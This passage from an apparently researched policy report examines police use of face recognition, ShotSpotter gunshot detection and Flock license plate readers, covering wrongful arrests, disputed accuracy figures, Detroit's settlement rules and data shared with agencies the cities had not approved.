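On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police eventually arrested Robert Williams, who was driving home from work outside the city when the theft took place. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Williams, describes how this happened. It gives his side of the lawsuit, which the city settled without admitting liability.

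1. **March 8, 2019:** A detective sent a still from the store's video for a face search. The picture was dark and blurry, and the cap hid part of the thief's face.
2. **March 11:** The Michigan State Police sent back Williams's name, based on an expired driver's license photo. The state also had his current license photo, but it had not come up as a likely match. The report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or grounds for an arrest.
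3. **July 30:** Donald Bussa, who had taken over the case, had failed to arrange a photo lineup with the store's employees. He held one with a security contractor who had only watched the video. Another detective had told her about the face recognition match, and she compared the lineup photos with a still from the video before picking Williams.
4. **The same day:** Bussa requested an arrest warrant. He wrote that face recognition had produced a "hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams, but not that she hadn't seen the theft. A sergeant from the timekeeping unit, who had no experience of investigations, approved the request.
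5. **August 24 and 25:** A prosecutor authorized the request and a magistrate issued the warrant. Bussa had not given either of them the video.
6. **January 9, 2020:** Police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, and jailed him for about 30 hours.

The search did get human review. Jennifer Coulson, a trained state examiner, chose Williams from hundreds of photos the software returned. In a deposition quoted by the Post, she explained, "I loved his facial hair growth pattern." Bussa, the contractor, the sergeant, the prosecutor and the magistrate each later relied on her choice, on the same blurry video, or on both.

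Bussa could have checked where Williams was during the theft. According to the complaint, police also had a license plate linked to the thief from other store thefts. The plate had no connection to Williams, and Bussa left it out of the warrant request.

Before the arrest, in September 2019, Detroit had adopted a policy that banned face searches for nonviolent thefts, but police did not apply it to leads they already had. The police chief at the time, James Craig, later called the investigation "sloppy." He also guessed that the software, used by itself, would misidentify people 96 percent of the time, which is the share of wrong names on a list of 25 candidates that includes the right person.

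### How often police skip corroboration

The Post found 75 police departments that used face recognition. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those had records detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match."

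The Post's figure of 15 out of 23 covers only departments that kept good records and handed them over, so it is not a national rate. Departments that keep no records could easily be worse. The Post also counted departments rather than arrests, so a single bad case was enough to put a department among the 15.

Some of the people arrested this way may be guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one suspect had pleaded guilty by the time of the Post's review. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying officers must be able to use common sense when comparing photos.

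In November 2026 a federal judge took a stricter view in another case from the same department. Florence police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. The judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling is an early one, and Osorio still has to prove his claims. But if other courts agree, corroboration will be a constitutional requirement that people can enforce by suing.

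Looking for other evidence also guards against mistakes unrelated to the software. In Miami, a search correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's security video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had cashed a legitimate $1,500 check on the same day that someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. He spent three days in jail because of a mistake that police could have found by checking the time of the transaction.

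### Why a second person may not be a second check

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when there are good reasons to doubt it. A 2012 study by a neuroscientist at University College London, described by the Post, found it among fingerprint examiners, who were more likely to declare a false match with a print when the computer listed it first. The examiners were experts doing a familiar task, so training alone may not solve the problem.

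Automation bias can also lead police to ignore better evidence. In 2019 police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery after a face recognition search, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

Showing the software's candidate to a witness repeats the software's test, because both look for a resemblance to the culprit. In a fair lineup of six photos, an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the other five do, so a witness who is guessing would pick him about one time in six. But face recognition has searched perhaps 250,000 people for the one who looks most like the culprit. Even if he is innocent, he is likely to be the closest match in the lineup, so an honest witness with a good memory may pick him. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post.

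Police can make the problem worse by steering the witness. In the St. Louis area, a security guard with a brain injury told officers he barely remembered the men who had attacked him. He put Christopher Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then urged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, and he switched to Gatlin. The guard's choice was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A body camera had recorded the lineup, but the defense received the recording only months after the arrest. After watching it, the judge barred the identification from court.

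An independent check uses something other than the suspect's face, such as phone location records, fingerprints or an alibi. Even height can be enough. New York police arrested Trevis Williams for public lewdness in April 2025 and held him for two days. "The guy they were looking for was [5-foot-6], and I'm 6-2," he said, as quoted in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

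### The count of wrongful arrests

In January 2025 the Post knew of eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face search. By April 2026 Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, had listed 14. Their list leaves out Vernau, whom the software identified correctly, and Osorio. Adding these two brings the total to at least 16. Lineups that included the software's candidate contributed to at least seven of the arrests on Yu and Wessler's list.

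The real number is almost certainly higher. New York's Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years, but the ACLU's list includes only one from the city. Most states don't explicitly require police to disclose that they used the software, so a defendant may never find out. Innocent people who plead guilty would not appear in the count.

Sixteen is a small number if police run tens of thousands of searches a year, but nobody has the figures to calculate a reliable error rate. The harm in each case can be severe. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Angela Lipps of Tennessee also spent six months in jail after a face recognition search in a North Dakota case. She sued in 2026, alleging that police had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match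 prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

Even the first and simplest check, a supervisor's review, may not happen. About a third of some 26,000 New York police searches went without one, according to *Biometrics* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. In November 2026 the city's inspector general for the police found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, but also found that the department largely complied with the city's POST Act. A department can publish the policies the act requires without making sure that anyone follows them.

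### Detroit's new rules

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to some of the strictest rules in the country. They appear in the settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and most of them address a particular failure in his case:

- Police may search only for suspects in violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, and may use only still images.
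- Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a lead.
- The report must describe any defects in the probe image. It must also state how many other photos of the candidate are in the database, which could reveal that a newer photo had failed to match.
- Police need independent evidence against a person before putting that person in a lineup. The officer running the lineup must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search.
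- A face search and a lineup together are not enough for an arrest. Police need further independent evidence and the written approval of two commanders.

The lineup rules matter most because they stop police from using a witness to confirm the software's match. Limiting face recognition to serious crimes would not have been enough. Detroit already had that limit in February 2023, when police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking.

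The settlement is also harder to undo than an ordinary police policy, because the court can enforce it until June 2028 and the department may not weaken the new protections before then. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the rules the best in the nation for agencies that insist on using the technology, though the group still opposes any police use of it.

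There is little evidence yet of their effect. The ACLU lists three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since. The lack of later cases is encouraging, but three cases in four years are too few to show a trend, and some cases take years to become public.

The settlement required an audit that could provide better evidence. For each arrest or warrant that followed a face search between 2017 and 2023, police had to record what independent evidence supported it and notify prosecutors if there was none. However, the police department's own civil rights division was to do the audit, and the settlement did not require it to publish the results. The department must also report the number of searches and leads to its civilian board each week, but it does not have to report how many led to arrests or what other evidence police had.

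### New Orleans and the private cameras

Detroit's rules assume that an examiner receives each match before an officer does, but police in New Orleans found a way to get matches without an examiner.

The city council banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, it voted to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. Police had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state facility and report their searches to the council.

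In May 2025 the Post revealed that police had also been receiving live alerts since early 2023 from Project NOLA, a nonprofit that ran a network of more than 200 cameras with face recognition. The software compared passersby with a list of wanted people and sent any match to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, including some for nonviolent crimes, but police left them out of their reports to the council. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April 2025 to review whether they complied with the law.

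The council had written its safeguards for a detective with a photo and time to wait for an examiner, but an officer with a live alert has to decide within minutes, before the person walks away. The city also had no formal contract with Project NOLA, so the council had no purchase to review, as with Palantir's free software.

The network also had successes. When ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, its cameras spotted two of them in the French Quarter, and police caught one shortly afterward. A council could reasonably allow live alerts for cases like this, but the New Orleans council never got to decide because police had started using the alerts without telling it.

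### The police case

Police value face recognition because a picture of an unknown person is often all they have. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, federal investigators used face recognition along with phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. New York police say the technology has helped close several high-profile violent cases and is never the sole basis for an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition*.

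Police also make mistakes without face recognition. In the US, 986 exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, involved a mistaken witness. A face search followed by a real investigation may well be safer than relying on a stranger's memory.

The software is also nearly perfect in laboratory tests on clear photos. But Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project told the Post that nobody had independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Counts of solved cases can't replace such a test, because police might have solved some of them without the software.

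### Live face recognition in Britain

British police have tested their software more openly, and they use it differently. Cameras on a marked van scan the faces of people walking past, and the software compares them with a watchlist prepared for that day. If it finds a match, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

The first major legal challenge came from Ed Bridges, whom South Wales Police had probably scanned in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favor. It found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force had argued that an officer checked every match, but the court did not think this was enough, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying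 faces. The judgment did not ban the technology, and the force resumed using it under new rules.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published a test of the software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. At the recommended threshold, with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the software recognized 89 percent of the listed people who walked past and gave a false alert for about one in 6,000 other passersby. With 1,000 people on the list, the false alert rate fell to about one in 60,000, as expected, because a shorter list gives fewer chances for a false match. The laboratory found no statistically significant racial difference at the recommended threshold, but at lower thresholds the software gave more false alerts for Black people.

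The Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests after alerts. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. Ten alerts are too few to measure bias precisely, but the imbalance is a reason to keep checking.

Error rates for face recognition depend heavily on what police divide by. Western Australia's police scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial in 2026 and reported nine incorrect alerts, an error rate of 0.00065 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated it. Police also reported 122 arrests, 146 contacts with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate alert, about 3 percent of alerts were wrong. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs this second figure, since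 the first measures how likely a passerby is to set off a false alert.

Live alerts have some advantages over searches of old footage. The watchlist is much smaller than a national database, the images are usually better, and the officer can ask the person for identification on the spot. Police approached each of the nine people in Western Australia but arrested none of them.

Retrospective searches, which compare a saved image with police photos, have caused more concern in Britain. In tests published in December 2025, the software for the national police database, set to a low threshold, returned a false match for 5.5 percent of Black people, 4 percent of Asian people and 0.04 percent of white people who were not in the database. Police leaders had earlier ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. According to The Guardian, they reversed the order after the share of searches producing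 a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent and forces complained about losing leads. Some of the lost leads were probably correct, but the reversal left human reviewers to catch errors that the higher threshold would have prevented.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some of those reviewers did not understand their role. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), some investigators didn't know that a retrospective search result was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, relying on the results led officers to act inappropriately. Inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

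A week earlier, the government had promised new laws on police face recognition and an independent watchdog. The watchdog will oversee current and future police technologies, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). To catch failures like those the inspectors found, it will need access to individual case files as well as the accuracy figures police already publish.

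## Gunshot detection, 2018–2026: disputes over what counts as success

In gunshot detection, the vendor's employees check the software's answer before police receive an alert, whereas police usually check face recognition results themselves. The best-known American system, ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, was operating in more than 100 US cities by 2021. Police, auditors and the vendor disagree about how well it works, partly because they judge it by different standards.

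### From a loud noise to a patrol car

The vendor typically installs 20 to 25 sensors per square mile, according to *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*. The system locates a sound by comparing when it reached each sensor. Sound travels about 343 meters per second, so if one sensor picks up a bang one second before another, the source is 343 meters closer to the first. The points with that difference in distance form a curve on the map. A third sensor adds another curve, and the sound came from a point where the curves cross. The system also uses the angle at which the sound arrived.

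The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how an alert reached officers there:

1. Software flagged a noise that resembled gunfire and calculated its location.
2. An employee at the vendor's review center listened to the recording and decided whether it was gunfire.
3. If so, an alert appeared on screens at the police district and the city's emergency dispatch center, and on some officers' phones.
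4. A police analyst reported the alert to a dispatcher, who sent officers with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress.
5. The officers looked for victims, suspects and evidence such as shell casings, then reported the outcome.

The vendor aims to finish its part within 60 seconds of the shot. Its reviewers have to use judgment. The Associated Press obtained a confidential 19-page manual with instructions for them to consider whether the audio pattern looked like "a sideways Christmas tree." The vendor replied that human review makes the results more accurate and consistent.

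Police want these alerts because people often don't report gunfire. A 2016 Brookings Institution study found that only 12.4 percent of shooting incidents in Washington, D.C., led to a 911 call. But the study used ShotSpotter's own data to count the gunfire, so if some of the alerts were fireworks, residents reported a larger share of the real gunfire than that.

### Two ways to count

SoundThinking advertises an accuracy rate of 97 percent. It commissioned Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which examined about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and calculated an accuracy of 97.69 percent. False positives, in which the company reported gunfire when there was none, made up 0.36 percent of the alerts.

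These figures depend on customers reporting errors. If a police department reported a possible mistake, the vendor investigated and decided whether it had made one. Any alert that nobody complained about counted as correct. Edgeworth checked the vendor's records and arithmetic but did not compare the alerts with independent evidence of gunfire.

Edgeworth tested whether customers that rarely reported errors had inflated the result. Leaving them out lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the figure doesn't depend on a few inattentive departments. But even a diligent department can't report an error it doesn't know about, and officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether someone fired a gun and left or set off a firecracker. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) concluded that the vendor's method of calculating its accuracy lacked reasonable scientific rigor.

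Chicago's inspector general instead counted what officers found. Between January 2020 and May 2021, officers responded to 50,176 alerts, and 4,556 of these led to a report of a crime that probably involved a gun. Those 4,556 were 9.1 percent of all alerts, or 10.9 percent of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

This figure misses gunfire that police find no trace of. A bullet may land in a vacant lot, the shooter may pick up the casings, and a revolver doesn't eject casings when fired. The inspector general also included alerts marked as duplicates, which could lower the rate if several alerts came from one shooting but only one led to a crime report. On the other hand, the 4,556 include cases of illegal gun possession, and someone caught with a gun near the site of an alert may not have fired it.

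### Why neither figure gives the true rate

Suppose two cities each receive 1,000 alerts. In City A most of the alerts are real gunfire, and in City B most are not. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts caused by gunfire | 700 | 200 |
| Alerts caused by something else | 300 | 800 |
| Alerts where officers find evidence of a gun crime | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms that police report to the vendor | 5 | 5 |
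| Share of alerts with evidence | 9% | 9% |
| Reported false positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| True share of alerts caused by gunfire | 70% | 20% |

The system is much better in City A, but the vendor's headline figure is the same in both cities, and so is the critics'. In each city, officers can classify only 95 of the 1,000 alerts. The vendor counts the other 905 as correct, while critics often treat them as false alarms.

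The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, covers 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings (13 percent), determined that 47 were unfounded (5 percent), and couldn't confirm the other 771. If police classified the confirmed and unfounded alerts correctly, the share of alerts caused by gunfire could be anywhere from 13 to 95 percent.

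The 5 percent figure is more than ten times the false positive rate that Edgeworth calculated. It covers only one month in one city, but it suggests that many of the false alarms police recognize never enter the vendor's error count.

To narrow the range, a city could fire guns and set off fireworks at known times and places, then see which produced alerts. It would also need to know how common each kind of sound is on its streets. SoundThinking's *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* asks about testing for false alerts, but answers with Edgeworth's 0.5 percent figure, which comes from customer complaints. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to a group that campaigns against the system, disputes the claim that the company has never published results from validation tests.

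### New York's contract

New York's contract with the vendor set a third standard. ShotSpotter had to detect and correctly locate at least 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered, and the city calculated its performance as:

published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In February 2022 the vendor sent police 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5. Its score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78 percent. The formula does not subtract false alarms, so another 200 alerts about firecrackers would have raised the score to 305 ÷ 335, or 91 percent, and met the target.

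False alerts could only improve SoundThinking's score under New York's formula, and the company could lose two weeks' fees for a borough if it missed the target there in at least two months of a quarter. This gave it a financial reason to send police doubtful sounds, although there is no evidence that it did so for this reason. SoundThinking nonetheless calls it "absolutely false" that it has no contractual liability for false alerts.

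By this standard, ShotSpotter did well in every borough except Manhattan, where it missed the target in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. The vendor blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors. In the first half of 2023 it met the target in all five boroughs.

The comptroller's auditors instead checked how many alerts police had confirmed, which was between 8 and 20 percent in the months they sampled. New York counted an alert as confirmed if there was a witness or a 911 call about a shooting, as well as physical evidence. The police department reasonably objected that evidence might turn up later, but it did not track whether any had.

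The auditors also estimated that police spent 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they could not confirm or considered unfounded. The police department replied that the officers were already on patrol and that their presence deters crime. The vendor argued that the audit focused on the wrong metrics. Responding to an unconfirmed alert can still be useful, since officers have to look before they can know whether someone needs help. But it takes time away from other police work, and the department was not measuring that loss.

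The audit did find that officers responded faster to alerts. In June 2023 they took 3 minutes 50 seconds on average to reach the scene, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about outdoor gunfire. The difference of 1 minute 38 seconds could matter to someone who is bleeding. It was much less than the five minutes claimed in publicly available data.

The New York City Comptroller concluded that the department's data did not support renewing the contract. His office declined to register a renewal in February 2025, but for a different reason. The vendor had tried to add a one-year extension option that procurement rules did not allow, according to *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025).

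### Effects on shootings and other emergencies

Even a perfectly accurate detector might not reduce gun violence. One study, summarized by Chicago's inspector general, followed 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found that ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests for murder and weapons offenses. But sensors usually cover only part of a county, so the study could have missed a local benefit.

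Studies of individual cities can focus more closely on the areas with sensors. A 2020 study of St. Louis found no significant reduction in crime attributable to gunshot detection. Police responses to reported gunfire rose by about 80 percent, while 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30 percent. Some residents may have stopped calling because they expected the sensors to alert police. Fewer calls could leave police without descriptions of shooters or cars, which the sensors cannot provide.

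The Policing Project, which received funding from the vendor, found a significant drop in gun violence in St. Louis after the sensors arrived. Most other studies have not found such a drop, according to *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*. The favorable result in PredPol's main trial also came from researchers with financial ties to the company.

Some alerts did come from serious crimes. In the 17 months that Chicago's inspector general examined, the crime reports that followed alerts included 242 homicides and 1,131 aggravated batteries with a handgun. The records don't show how many of these crimes the police would have learned about from a 911 call anyway.

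The alerts may also delay help for other people. Campaign Zero, which campaigns against the system, claims that it slows responses to 911 calls. SoundThinking denies this. The increase in police responses in St. Louis makes a delay plausible, since officers checking an alert can't answer another call, but it doesn't show that anyone waited longer.

If alerts do cause delays elsewhere, a city that measures only how fast officers reach gunshot alerts will miss those delays. Whether the faster responses are worth the delays depends on how many alerts involve someone who needs urgent help, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

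SoundThinking calls reducing gun violence the "wrong expectation" for its system. The company has a point, because a detector can help paramedics find a victim without stopping the next shooting. *Firearm Acoustic Detection in Hartford, Connecticut* cites evidence that prompt attention improves survival after gunshot injuries. But Chicago's police orders made ShotSpotter part of the department's strategy for reducing gang violence. If a city wants the system for faster medical help, it should say so before buying it and then measure survival.

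### A reason to stop people

Chicago's inspector general also found that only 2.1 percent of alerts matched a report of police stopping someone, although poor record-keeping probably left other stops uncounted. In those 1,056 cases, officers stopped 1,740 people. They patted someone down in 825 of the cases and recovered a gun in 152.

Some officers also used the alerts to justify stops unrelated to any particular gunshot. In a sample of 72 other stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter, ten cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for suspicion or for how the officer handled the stop. This is use drift, because officers were using a tool for locating gunfire to help justify searching people who happened to be nearby. False alerts could make this worse, since frequent fireworks could make a street look as if it had many guns.

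### Chicago turns the system off

Chicago installed gunshot detection sensors in 2003 and later judged them too expensive and ineffective, then tried ShotSpotter in 2012. In 2018 it signed a three-year, $33 million contract that covered 12 police districts and made the city the vendor's largest customer. Chicago adopted the terms of Louisville's contract instead of seeking its own bids.

In December 2020, eight months before that contract was to expire, the city extended it to August 2023. The inspector general published the 9.1 percent figure in August 2021, five days after the original expiry date. If the city had waited, it could have seen at least the early results before deciding. The inspector general made no recommendations but concluded that the available data did not clearly show the system's value, and that the city might need better records to make a well-informed decision.

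Brandon Johnson promised to end Chicago's gunshot detection contract when he ran for mayor in 2023, and he shut the system down in September 2024. He called it "walkie-talkies on a stick" and argued that it concentrated surveillance and aggressive policing in Black and Brown neighborhoods. His police superintendent and about two-thirds of the city council opposed the shutdown, according to Hecke (2026), in *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*. Denver's mayor had also gone against his council when he kept cameras it had voted against.

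Both sides have since cited figures that are weaker evidence than they seem. WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that homicides in Chicago fell by about 29 percent in 2025, the first full year without the sensors, and by about 32 percent in the neighborhoods that used to have them. So the shutdown did not lead to an obvious rise in killings. But homicides were falling across the city, and these figures don't show whether they would have fallen further with ShotSpotter.

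Hecke's outlet, CWB Chicago, identified 95 cases since the shutdown in which shooting victims in the old coverage areas appeared to wait a long time for help. Sixty-one percent of these victims died, compared with about 21 percent of everyone shot in the city in 2026. Some might have lived if police had received an alert, but people who die quickly cannot call for help, so they are more likely to be found late. The outlet did not provide a similar count for the years when the sensors were on.

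WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) describes a poll of 1,108 adults in which 69 percent thought a new system would probably speed up police responses and 59 percent thought it would probably send police to false reports of gunfire. Black and Latino residents were more likely than white residents to support a new system. That complicates Johnson's argument, although people who want faster help don't necessarily accept more stops.

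### The search for a replacement

Johnson promised to replace ShotSpotter with a system that covered all neighborhoods. Nine companies, including SoundThinking, submitted bids, but the search stalled. In June 2026, some of the mayor's council allies questioned whether the city needed gunshot detection at all, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026).

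On October 20, 2026, the city's chief procurement officer announced a pilot in six districts, all on the South and West sides. She said the city would use the pilot to independently evaluate vendors' claims before making a long-term investment. Council members saw the pilot as another delay. On November 3, nearly 72 percent of voters urged the mayor to replace the old system, and a week later the procurement officer said the city would test several companies' products instead of one.

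The council then voted on November 18 to give her 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The deadline pressures the city to act, but it may also lead the city to sign another contract before it has test results.

Chicago's pilot could start in early 2027 and may include ZeroEyes, software that looks for visible guns in security camera footage, according to Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026). Comparing ZeroEyes with microphones would be difficult because a camera can spot a gun that nobody fires but will miss a shot around the corner. The city would have to decide whether it wants to find guns, gunfire or wounded people before it could say which product worked best.

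## License plate readers, 2023–2026: how shared networks outgrew their approved use

License plate records can be shared much more widely than gunshot alerts, which go to police in the city that pays for the sensors. Police in Round Rock, Texas, have 43 plate readers and share the data with 1,453 agencies, more than half of them outside the state, according to KUT News' *Austin-area cities are abandoning their Flock cameras* (2026). A council that approves cameras to catch local car thieves may also be helping police in states with very different laws on immigration, abortion and drugs.

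### How one search reaches thousands of cameras

A plate reader records each car's plate number, make, color and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, and sends the record to the vendor's database. Police can search these records to see where a car has been. They can also put a plate on a hot list, which triggers an alert when a camera reads that plate.

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) explains how sharing works in Flock's system. Each customer's cameras form a network. A police department can keep its network private, share it with agencies it names, or open it to every agency within a certain distance, in the state, or in the country. Stores, malls and homeowner associations can let police search their cameras, but Flock says these private customers cannot search police cameras.

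National lookup is the widest setting, and an administrator turns it on by checking one box. It lets police follow a suspect across state lines, as the police chief of SeaTac, Washington, told his city council. But an agency that joins a regional or national lookup also opens its own cameras to the other members, according to the Texas Tribune. Police in Renton, Washington, had a list of 91 organizations that shared data with them, yet some of their searches covered up to 6,511 networks.

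The setting that controls who can search the cameras can matter more than anything in the contract. Councils usually vote on a price and a number of cameras, and changing that setting does not require a new vote.

The number of outside searches can be misleading, however. A sheriff's office in Coweta County, Georgia, ran 6,700 searches in one month that included Texas state police cameras. A corporal there told the Tribune that all of them were nationwide and none focused on Texas. The logs also record what an officer searched for but not whether a camera had seen the car, so a town with a million outside searches has exposed its data to many people but may have given them very little of it.

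### Access that local police had not approved

Illinois passed a law in 2023 against sharing license plate data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. After news reports about the search, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias' office began an audit, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025).

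The auditors sampled 12 local agencies and found that US Customs and Border Protection could search Illinois cameras through a pilot program with Flock. Giannoulias's office said that Flock's own leadership had not known about the pilot (Wednesday Journal, *State says Flock Safety broke the law*, 2025). He did not say that border agents had been looking for immigration information, so the audit showed that they had access but not that they used it for a banned purpose. Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide and admitted that it had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information."

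The University of Washington researchers requested records from 48 agencies in their state and found Border Patrol searches in the logs of at least 17. Ten of these had not explicitly agreed to share data with the Border Patrol, including Renton, whose sharing list had no agencies outside Washington. The researchers could not tell whether these ten departments had checked the national lookup box or whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access in another way. Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) says the researchers' report contains "many mischaracterizations and factual errors."

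Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood learned of the federal searches from the researchers, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. But Auburn and Lakewood had been sharing data directly with the Border Patrol, and someone in each department had apparently approved that setting. Sedro-Woolley refused the researchers' request for its logs, saying it had never run the reports.

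The police department in Mountain View, California, had a policy stricter than state law, under which even California agencies needed the department's approval to search its cameras. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that Flock, the vendor, turned on a nationwide setting for the city's first camera from August to November 2024 without the department's permission or knowledge. Several federal agencies searched that camera. Flock did not keep records for the period, so nobody can determine whether the agencies obtained any data.

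A statewide setting was also active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras until police turned it off on January 5, 2026. Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) found that about 75 agencies had approval, but more than 250 agencies without it had run about 600,000 searches in roughly a year.

The city credits an audit that the police department started itself. The Voice reports that its public records request, filed the previous July, partly prompted that audit. Police had regularly audited the system earlier, but they had mostly checked searches by their own officers, and the unapproved access came from outside the department.

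In 2026, a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, used a records request to get the city's search logs, which showed that 459 outside organizations had run nearly 1.6 million searches in six months. The city had authorized only 83 agencies, and its own police had run 5,078 searches, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town’s Flock data reached 459 agencies*.

In FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*, a councilman said city staff found that they had correctly configured the system to block statewide and national sharing. A city spokesperson said Flock had since disclosed a bug that made Pflugerville's records appear in national searches. Flock's monthly dashboard reports to the police had shown only searches by the department and its approved partners, so a chief who read every report would have concluded that the safeguard was working. The resident found the problem because the search logs included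 information missing from the dashboard.

### Searches run for someone else

In San Francisco, the outside searches went through an agency that did have permission to use the plate data. The city's police share that data with 319 California agencies, including the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which passes information between local, state and federal police. The center let another organization, the Western States Information Network, use its access at night. The network's analysts then ran searches for about three dozen federal and out-of-state agencies, although California law bars police from sharing plate data with such agencies. The analysts said they did not know about the law, according to the minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026).

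The San Francisco police found this themselves in a routine audit in May 2026, and the chief cut off the center's access. Piedmont Exedra's *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco’s camera system* (2026) reported that the audit identified 299 improper searches over about a year, or 0.005 percent of the total. That percentage implies about 6 million searches. An auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing any of the 299. Police could find them because the analysts had named the outside agencies in the log entries. Without those names, the searches would have looked like ordinary ones by an approved partner.

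Each improper search also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies. All of them could have found it in their own logs, but San Francisco's police say they were the only ones who did.

The reasons for the searches ranged from homicide and kidnapping to theft and poaching, according to a list that Mission Local (2026) saw. Police found no references to immigration enforcement or abortion, and said no federal or out-of-state agency had ever had direct access. Brian Hofer of Secure Justice disputes the claim about access. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that he counted more than 1.7 million searches by 3,841 agencies outside California in 2024 and 2025.

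Flock said the 299 searches did not result from any fault in its software, and that appears to be right. Better settings might not have prevented them, because a setting controls which accounts can search but not whom the person using the account is helping. In Washington, a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches in May 2025 and gave "ICE," the usual abbreviation for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, as the reason. The searches covered 89 networks, including those of at least ten other local agencies.

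### Lawful uses that few people expected

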